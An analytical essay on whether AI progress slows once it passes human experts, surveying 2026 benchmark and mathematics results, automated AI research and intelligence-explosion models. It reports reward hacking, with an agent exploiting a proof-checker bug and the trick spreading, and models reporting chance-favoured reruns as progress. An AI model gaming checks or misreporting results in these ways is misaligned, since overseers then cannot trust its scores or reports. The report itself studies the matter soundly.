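Rarely used programming languages give a rough test of the tax. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five deliberately strange ones. One has only eight commands, and programs in another look like the script of a play. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, about 2,000 under the best known of the five strange languages, and 11 under the rarest. The best models solved every problem in Python. No model solved more than 11.2% in the strange languages, even with the full documentation. No model that worked from the documentation or a few examples solved anything above the easiest level. Adding three worked examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points.

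The models failed partly because the inventors of these languages made them hard on purpose, but models also struggle with new material that was not designed to be hard. In *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote or collected knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen, and leading models struggled to learn it from documents supplied with the task. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares ways of teaching models new programming languages that have almost no existing code. Further training worked better than putting documentation or examples in the prompt, which supports Davidson's view that a write-up alone is not enough. Models still had trouble with hard problems under both approaches.

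In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let six AI agents work on four of the five strange languages with files, tools and an interpreter they could run as often as they liked. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had previously solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any language, solved 99.7%, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent solved 11.3%. The stronger agents mostly avoided writing in the strange language. They wrote Python programs to generate the code, then ran that code and corrected the Python. When the researchers forbade this, success rates fell by up to 63 percentage points, Vaughan (2026) reports in a second article.

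The best agents faced almost no penalty on unfamiliar problems when they could test their work instantly and translate the problem into something familiar. Some new AI methods will meet both conditions. For example, an AI could describe a modest change to the Transformer in familiar terms and test it at small scale with little compute. The penalty should be highest for methods that resemble nothing in the training data and show their strengths only in large, slow experiments. Those methods are also the most likely to matter for a jump beyond human level.

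Davidson expects developers to face most of this extra difficulty only once, because they can improve how models learn, and a model that can master one unfamiliar method from little data can master the next. AI could eventually have an advantage over human experts in learning new methods, since no person has long experience with a new method and thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at the same time and pool what they learn.

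Others doubt that AI would get that far so easily. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at finding new paradigms. One reader of Davidson's essay thought that a real intelligence explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do. Researchers must keep relearning which experiments are worth running as the field changes, and a slow learner's judgment would always be out of date. If that is right, the added difficulty of training could prevent the acceleration that Davidson relies on to overcome it. Davidson answers that people would keep doing the parts of research with the least data until fairly late in the process. That would help, but it would also limit research to the speed at which people can think.

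### The evaluation problem

To improve an AI, developers need to know which of two versions is better. They can compare both with an expert's answer until the AI passes expert level, when experts may be unable to tell which is better or may need weeks to find out. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Developers would need frequent, numerical feedback on general ability that still works above human level, and would have to produce more of it as fast as AI improved. Nobody knows how to do this, and without such feedback, improvement could stall or go wrong.

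Training with automatically scored tests would stall if the tests were too easy, because every new version of the AI would get full marks. Flawed tests would also be a problem, because an AI under strong pressure to score well tends to find the flaws, and training then rewards it for exploiting them instead of for learning the skill. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Proof checking is among the most reliable forms of automatic scoring, so flaws are likely to be more common in tests of broader abilities.

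AI can help by writing new tests as fast as old ones stop being useful. Developers could also have AIs compete with each other, since one will win however good both are, or have one AI set problems for another to solve. These methods can still produce a score when the AIs are far above human level, but it is unclear whether that score measures general intelligence or only skill at that kind of contest.

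The alternative is to judge AI by results that matter in themselves, such as scientific progress. Those results are harder to fake, but the feedback is rare and noisy. Suppose one version of an AI chooses successful research projects 50% of the time and the next version 55%. Developers would need the outcomes of about 1,600 projects from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. They can finish in a day if each project is a program that runs for a minute, but they will never run enough projects if each one takes six months and a large share of the company's chips.

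The problem may be milder in AI research than in most fields. Davidson notes that AI companies do this research themselves, so they can study their systems' failures directly and have AI write tests that target those failures. Developers can also score some parts of the work without relying on human judgment. If a new training method produces a better model with the same amount of computation, they can measure the improvement even when nobody understands the method. But they can only measure improvement at things they can test, and research directions remain hard to score.

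### How large the slowdown might be

Davidson expects the ceiling and the paradigm tax to have fairly minor effects. He would be surprised if they made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. In his example, they lengthen one from five months to seven and a half, but progress still accelerates because they slow every stage equally.

He notes that the ceiling's effect could be smaller still. In many fields, training data has been getting closer to the best that experts can provide, and he finds it plausible that software progress in those fields has not slowed. If the ceiling had a large effect, some slowing should have appeared as the data approached it. He also considers the possibility that data gets steadily harder to improve until it reaches the ceiling, and no harder after that. Past trends would then already include the slowdown, and progress above the ceiling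 could be faster than they suggest. He leans towards a single drop at the ceiling instead, because he sees extracting data and constructing it as different activities.

The absence of a slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks, since something else may have hidden it. Davidson himself gives the example of 2025, when a shortage of good internet text held AI back but reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Developers can also keep hiring better experts, as they have been doing, until AI reaches the level of the best ones, after which there is nobody better to hire.

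Davidson chose the factor of two by judgment rather than deriving it from a model. It includes no separate allowance for the evaluation problem. It also leaves out the time before AI matches people at AI research, when he thinks a shortage of data on skills such as choosing experiments could cause a significant delay. An AI could meet DeepMind's lower bar for AGI before that point, in which case the delay would fall within the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

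The time added by a factor-of-two slowdown depends on how long the explosion would have taken without it. If it would have taken five months, the data problems add at most another five. If slow experiments or a shortage of chips had already stretched it to four years, the same factor would add four more years.

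## What happened after AI passed human experts at some tasks

In a few fields, AI has already gone beyond the human work it could learn from, which provides some evidence on whether its progress then slows down. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they beat the world champions, but board games are simple environments with fixed rules and an exact measure of success. Mathematics is a harder test, and AI went from school competitions to famous open problems in little more than a year. Over the same period, it remained worse than experts at research tasks that no program can score, and people disagree about what that implies for the catch-up hypothesis.

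### What a slowdown would look like in the data

A catch-up slowdown would appear as a bend in a graph of ability against effective compute, at the point where AI passes the best experts. To see the bend, researchers need a scale with equal steps that extends above the experts, and they need to know where the experts fall on it. Very few measures of AI meet all three conditions.

Most benchmarks report the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a model solves, which cannot exceed 100. Suppose every problem has the same difficulty d, and a model of ability a solves each one with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), a formula that test designers often use. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If ability then rises by one unit every six months, the next four scores are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although the model has improved at a constant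 rate. A real slowdown at this stage would be almost invisible, because if ability rose by only half a unit in the following six months, the score would be 98.9% instead of 99.3%.

Mistakes in the benchmark can easily hide a difference that small. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures in which about 6% of the test labels are wrong or ambiguous. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. An overall percentage makes those gains look minor.

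METR's "time horizon" has no such ceiling. It measures the length of software tasks that an AI completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying a task's length by the same amount does not always add the same difficulty. For AI, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A bend in the graph could therefore come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

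The estimates also become less precise as fewer of the test tasks are hard for the models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the scale is based on how long people take to do the tasks, a long horizon shows how much human work an AI can match, but not how far it exceeds the best people at that work.

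The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index with no maximum score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. These scores can keep rising, but they do not by themselves show what the best human mathematician would score.

Open problems avoid part of this difficulty. Nobody knows the answer in advance, and an AI that solves a problem experts have worked on for decades has passed them, at least on that problem.

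### Mathematics and theoretical computer science, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. This was enough for a gold medal, though a few students solved all six.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is much harder. Its problems have known answers but can take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models solved under 2% of them when Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had expected 32% by the end of 2026. By the formula above, models gained about 3.5 units of ability in the first 13 months and 3.2 in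 the next nine, so progress sped up slightly. The formula fits only roughly, because FrontierMath's problems vary a lot in difficulty.

Todd had also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The catch-up hypothesis gives a reason to expect one, because known answers are what people can supply. The gap turned out to be very short. In September 2026, the same month FrontierMath scores reached 94%, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem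 of this kind was about 2054. His own estimate had been a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

More results followed within weeks. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. There is a formal version of the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

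Matrix multiplication comes closest to providing one continuous scale for both human progress and the AI progress that followed. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and researchers have tried for decades to lower ω. The method taught at school has ω = 3. Experts had lowered the record to about 2.376 by 1990 and about 2.371 by 2024, a gain of less than 0.005 in 34 years. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI-generated method lowered it to 2.25, a gain more than twenty times as large as everything experts had achieved since 1990. On 24 November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, which surprised the many researchers who had expected the answer to be 2. The proof also means that ω can't be used to measure further progress. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

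This record is strong evidence against the claim that AI stalls when it runs out of human examples, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim that each step takes more effort. People seldom hear about the problems AI failed to solve, and there is no agreed way to measure how much harder one famous conjecture is than another. Calendar dates also don't show how much computing power was used. If a company used a hundred times as much computing power on mathematics in 2026 as in 2025, its progress per unit of computing power could have fallen while its results came faster. AI's help with AI research could hide a slowdown in the same way. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found abilities there advancing about twice as fast as before.

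### A record that rose without a new idea

*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a less impressive case. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians can produce all of its solutions in fractions by combining a few of them. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions they need to start with, not counting those that can produce only finitely many solutions by themselves. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

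The AI searches of 2026 raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve much faster than earlier work had. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and no one found one of rank at least 29 until 2024. Although anyone can check that the solutions are correct and independent, AI's contribution was to extend a technique that Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. The searches did not settle whether ranks have a limit.

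A catch-up slowdown might look like this in its early stages. AI would get a burst of results from applying existing methods more thoroughly than people had time to, and then need new methods, which come more slowly. Not all the other results of 2026 fit that description, though. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof contains a completely new construction. Finding out which case is typical would take a survey of many such proofs by people who know each field.

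### Research that no program can score

In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that try to fix well-defined failures of AI models, such as deception and flattery. An agent proposes a fix, trains a small model for about 30 minutes, checks the model's score on a set of safety benchmarks and tries again. The best of the agents' methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

In the same field and month, AI did far worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had a model write 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence. Scores from other researchers favoured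 the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it thought for longer, so more computing power helped. However, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. Each score in the original test has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the rerun is weak evidence that models are getting worse, but it shows no progress like that in mathematics.

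Part of the failure comes from a bias that developers can probably correct. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions and, by implication, on only a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one.

The human standard is also shaky. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The test also rewards agreement with the researchers, so a better judge would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

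Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when the data given to one type of model has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

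The agents did all the engineering, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. They debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped the good hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in much the same ways.

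The sample is very small, and the reviewers seem likely to have been somewhat biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The bias would have to be large, though, for acceptable papers to score a 1 and a 2.

Epoch AI set two models a task that falls between these projects and a scored benchmark, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human invention's gain. The figure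 fell to 15% once Epoch excluded improvements outside the task and allowed for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, then reported the results as progress. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably read about the human technique in training but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

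Epoch's test falls between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The models had a number to improve, but each measurement was noisy and took hours of processor time, so they could not try thousands of ideas and keep the best. Agents do better when measurements take little processor time. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline at training a small language model quickly, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

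The newest models are still weak at work that needs judgment. METR added tasks of this kind to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

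### Slower above the experts, or still below them

These results could mean that the catch-up slowdown happens only in work that is hard to check. In mathematics, once AI has no better human examples to learn from, it can learn from proofs that pass a checker, so the limits of human work don't hold it back much. Nothing comparable replaces human examples in choosing research directions, so AI stays close to the level people can demonstrate. The flat scores on TASTE are consistent with this interpretation.

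These results could also mean only that AI is further behind in open-ended work. The hypothesis is about what happens after AI reaches expert level. AI was still below the experts in every one of these studies, so they can't show how fast it will improve once it catches up.

The second reading is right about the evidence. None of the three main studies tests progress beyond expert level, and TASTE could not have done so with any model. But this should give little reassurance to people who expect a short gap, because the lag still needs explaining. If AI reaches expert level by learning from human work, models should have done well on TASTE, because they were trained on an enormous number of research papers and some of the people they competed with had only six months' experience.

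One possible explanation is that papers record results and leave out the months of discarded ideas behind them. Kosoy suggested something similar when she argued that examples of long research would be scarce. Another possible explanation is that human examples were never enough, and that in mathematics much of AI's progress, both up to expert level and past it, came from the checker. In that case, AI might approach human experts slowly in open-ended work and pull away from them just as slowly, with no change of pace at their level. AGI would arrive later than progress in mathematics suggests, and the gap between AGI and superintelligence would begin with AI already far ahead of people in everything a machine can score.

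People who expect fast progress can reply that the share of research AI can do keeps growing, and that each newly automated part speeds up work on the rest. But *Underdetermination at the frontier* argues that the tasks AI has taken over so far may be unusually easy to describe and assess. If so, rapid progress on them only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner. Nobody has yet observed a firm limit, which could mean that there isn't one or that AI hasn't reached it.

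The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart would be to give the same open-ended test to each new generation of models until they pass the experts. If the slowdown is real, scores should rise to about expert level and then flatten, whereas if AI is merely late, they should keep rising. The scoring should not depend on experts' opinions. For example, researchers could collect project ideas from models and experts, carry out all of them without knowing which came from which, and compare the results.

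A second experiment would keep the task the same and vary only the amount of feedback. Epoch could let agents check their score ten times on its training-method problem, then a thousand times, and do the same with human researchers. If the agents fell further behind people when they had fewer checks, limited feedback would be the likely cause of the lag. If the number of checks made no difference, the cause would be something else, perhaps difficulty forming ideas. AI companies could also publish how much computing power their models used on each open problem, including the ones they failed to solve. This would show whether progress in mathematics has required more computing power since AI passed the experts.

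Researchers could afford such tests mainly on small training experiments, though, and the disagreement is mostly about long, expensive projects.

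## Automated AI research as a way out of the slowdown

Progress above expert level could slow down and then recover, because AI is learning to do AI research. AI that does research finds better software, which makes the next AI more capable or lets it run on less compute, so the same chips can do more research than before. If this loop is strong enough, it leads to a software intelligence explosion. Better chips would feed a similar but slower loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately.

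### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of a takeoff with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, the effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once AI does most of the research, the effort grows with AI's ability. Progress speeds up if effort grows faster than recalcitrance and slows down if it grows more slowly.

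A catch-up slowdown raises recalcitrance, while automated research raises optimisation power. We cannot use the ratio to tell which effect is larger, because neither quantity has a unit of measurement.

### Why progress accelerates or fades

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses quantities that researchers can at least estimate. Its toy model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and the number of chips stays fixed. One AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

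Later discoveries are harder. If the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the third takes 18, two AIs need three months for the second and four AIs need four and a half months for the third. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, two AIs finish the second in 1.5 months and four AIs finish the third in a little over one month. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and any number of doublings fits into eight months. Real growth would level off eventually, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually bend such curves into an S shape long before they reach infinity.

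Research gets harder in both cases. Progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time the number of AIs doubles.

Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many AIs do the work:

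time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, the same time if r is 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion. Outside the toy model, AI becomes more capable as well as more efficient. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's total intellectual output as doubling its efficiency would.

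The gap between AGI and superintelligence can be short even if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 20 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | 15 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

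Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. For scale, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings. If superintelligence is only five doublings beyond AGI, even a fizzling loop of automated AI research could reach it within a year.

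### Estimates of r

People still direct most AI research, so researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. The central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems.

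Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgment. They think improvements made after the main training run could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that gains in ability could plausibly do the same again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. They reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power and the AIs in their scenario would not. The adjustments are about as large as the measurements, and the final range includes values well below and well above 1.

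More recent estimates are similar. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report their central estimates of r as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a fizzle. Using an average of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. This assumes full automation at the start, a constant r and no other obstacle. Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so it is not a wholly independent check on his earlier work.

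Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The estimates use the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running them. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting people who have published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Rapid growth in computing power probably made past researchers look more productive than they were. In the other direction, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

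Cunningham and colleagues use a broader measure of effort that includes both computing power and people. They assume that these two inputs and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1. Their full condition also includes how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. In their rough calculation, the acceleration would sustain itself only if one extra point on Epoch's index of AI ability made research at least 15% more productive, and the actual figure was about 9% and rising.

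### Adding a catch-up slowdown to the model

Suppose AI has to take five steps to get from human level to superintelligence. Without a shortage of human examples, the first step takes 6 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The five steps then take about 17 months in all. If each step is a doubling of software, this corresponds to an r of about 2.1.

The catch-up slowdown lengthens these times, because AI has to make its own examples and master methods that no human has written about. It could lengthen every step by the same factor, or the factor could grow from one step to the next.

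| Handicap | Months for steps 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 17 months |
| 1.5 at every step | 9.0, 6.3, 4.4, 3.1, 2.2 | 25 months |
| None at step 1, then 1.5 times larger at each step | 6.0, 6.3, 6.6, 6.9, 7.3 | 33 months |
| The same growth up to step 3, then constant | 6.0, 6.3, 6.6, 4.6, 3.2 | 27 months |

A constant handicap delays superintelligence by eight months, but progress still accelerates, because each step remains 0.7 times as long as the last. If the handicap instead grows by half at every step, progress slows, because each step is 5% longer than the one before, as if r had fallen from 2.1 to 0.93. If the handicap stops growing after the third step, the usual acceleration returns.

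Early results could be misleading. After two steps, the AI with the growing handicap is three months ahead of the one with the constant handicap, but it finishes eight months later. An observer would learn more by comparing the two steps, to see whether the second was shorter, than from how quickly AI completed either one.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, draws the same distinction in a different model. Improvements compound if each gain in AI's research ability boosts later research by more than the rising difficulty of further gains slows it. Making all research more or less productive, as a constant handicap does, changes the speed of progress but not whether improvements compound. In his main scenarios, research keeps getting harder as AI approaches the limit of its current methods, so the acceleration eventually ends, though a new method could move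 the limit and start another burst.

In Burtsev's model, the time from AGI to superintelligence ranges from 72 years with no feedback to less than half a year with the strongest feedback he tried. It is about 12 years if the feedback compounds only weakly and stops compounding before AGI. These figures are not forecasts, because he chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different possibilities and set the timescale so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback. They show that a model of this kind can produce almost any gap until someone measures the feedback.

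### Whether the handicap stays the same

Forethought's conclusion that data shortages won't stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating depends on the premise that the shortages hinder progress roughly equally at every stage. Davidson argues that neither the first nor the second step above human level can draw on better human work, which makes both steps harder. He sees no reason why this should affect the second more than the first.

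This argument shows that AI lacks the same thing at every stage, but replacing it could still become harder. Davidson expects people to keep helping until fairly late in the process, so the handicap may be small at first and grow as the work moves beyond what they can do. The old human material would also become less useful gradually, since the first methods AI invents will probably resemble the Transformer, while the fifth generation may have little in common with it. And if answers take longer to check as the problems get harder, each good training example will take more effort to produce than the last.

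With a fixed stock of chips, using more computing power to generate data would leave less for other research. Transformer reports guesses that AI companies already use around 20% of their computing power this way. If the share rose to 60%, only half as much would be left for everything else. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", but companies can't hire anyone better than the best existing experts, however much they pay.

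The handicap may also shrink, because more efficient software reduces the compute needed to generate examples, and an AI that has mastered one unfamiliar method from little data should find the next one easier. Past trends may already include some of the handicap's growth. If so, adding a growing handicap to the historical value of r would count the same difficulty twice.

Davidson's conclusion also holds if the handicap grows slowly. If each step would otherwise take 0.7 times as long as the last, progress accelerates as long as the handicap grows by less than 43% per step. The margin is much smaller when r is lower. At r = 1.2, the bottom of the range of central estimates that Chan and colleagues report, a handicap that grew by just over 12% with each doubling would stop the acceleration.

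A less obvious problem is that Forethought's essay treats two similar losses differently. Davidson says that progress on fixed chips might be half as fast if some software gains depend on ever larger training runs, and in that case he would halve r. For gains that depend on human data, he lengthens each step and leaves r unchanged. Leaving r unchanged is right if each improvement takes, say, 1.5 times as much research. But past estimates of r count the benefits of better human data as software progress, so r should fall if that source of gains becomes permanently weaker.

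If data provided half of past software progress and now improves half as much for the same growth in research, r falls by a quarter. An estimate of 1.4 becomes 1.05, and 1.2 becomes 0.9. The general argument for a constant handicap cannot rule this out. Ruling it out would require measuring how much more research each successive improvement in data takes, especially in fields where AI has already passed the experts.

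### When AI can do only part of the research

The model of Eth and Davidson begins with full automation, but a catch-up slowdown could begin earlier, while AI still lacks some research skills. Making AI cheaper would then help only up to a point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into tasks that can only partly substitute for one another, with people doing the ones that AI cannot. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research cannot exceed

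L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the human researchers could do alone and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With the paper's value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half the tasks could increase research at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

A company could therefore make rapid progress before AI had learned every part of the job. But if AI stalled at half the tasks, cheaper software would not raise the limit. AI would have to learn new skills, which a catch-up slowdown makes harder.

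### Ideas get harder to find

Many people doubt an intelligence explosion because research in most fields has become less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) documents this in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

Eth and Davidson accept this, and r already allows for it. Computer hardware, for example, needed ever more research and still improved very quickly. Davidson has estimated that the cost of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though the figure may be somewhat too high. If chips had been able to do their own research, that rate would have been far more than enough for an explosion. Whether an explosion happens depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with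 how fast the supply of researchers grows.

But r must eventually fall to zero, at the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits just above human level, partly because human-level AI will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. This is plausible, but r could fall below 1 well before AI reaches those limits. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested models of this kind only against growth rates of a few percent a year.

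Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could speed up and then stall well short of any physical limit. If automated research can improve only the process that uses half of an AI's computing, halving what that process uses reduces the total from 100 to 75. Two more halvings bring it to 62.5 and then about 56. The total never falls below 50, so the whole system becomes at most twice as efficient, however much that one process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and least in designing new architectures. Progress would then be fast at first and slow later, much as it would be with a growing handicap.

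### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company could have a huge number of automated researchers and still have most of them waiting for chips to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

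If computing power accounts for two thirds of the input to research and labour for one third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, then doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The effective value of r is then a third of the usual estimate, which puts it below 1.

However, better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company that could run 100 experiments can run 200 equally informative ones on the same hardware. Eth and Davidson think this might be enough to sustain rapid progress. But the efficiency gain doesn't help if an experiment is informative only when it uses a certain share of the computing power of the largest training runs, say 1%. The company can then run only 100 experiments with the computing power of one such run, however efficient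 its software becomes.

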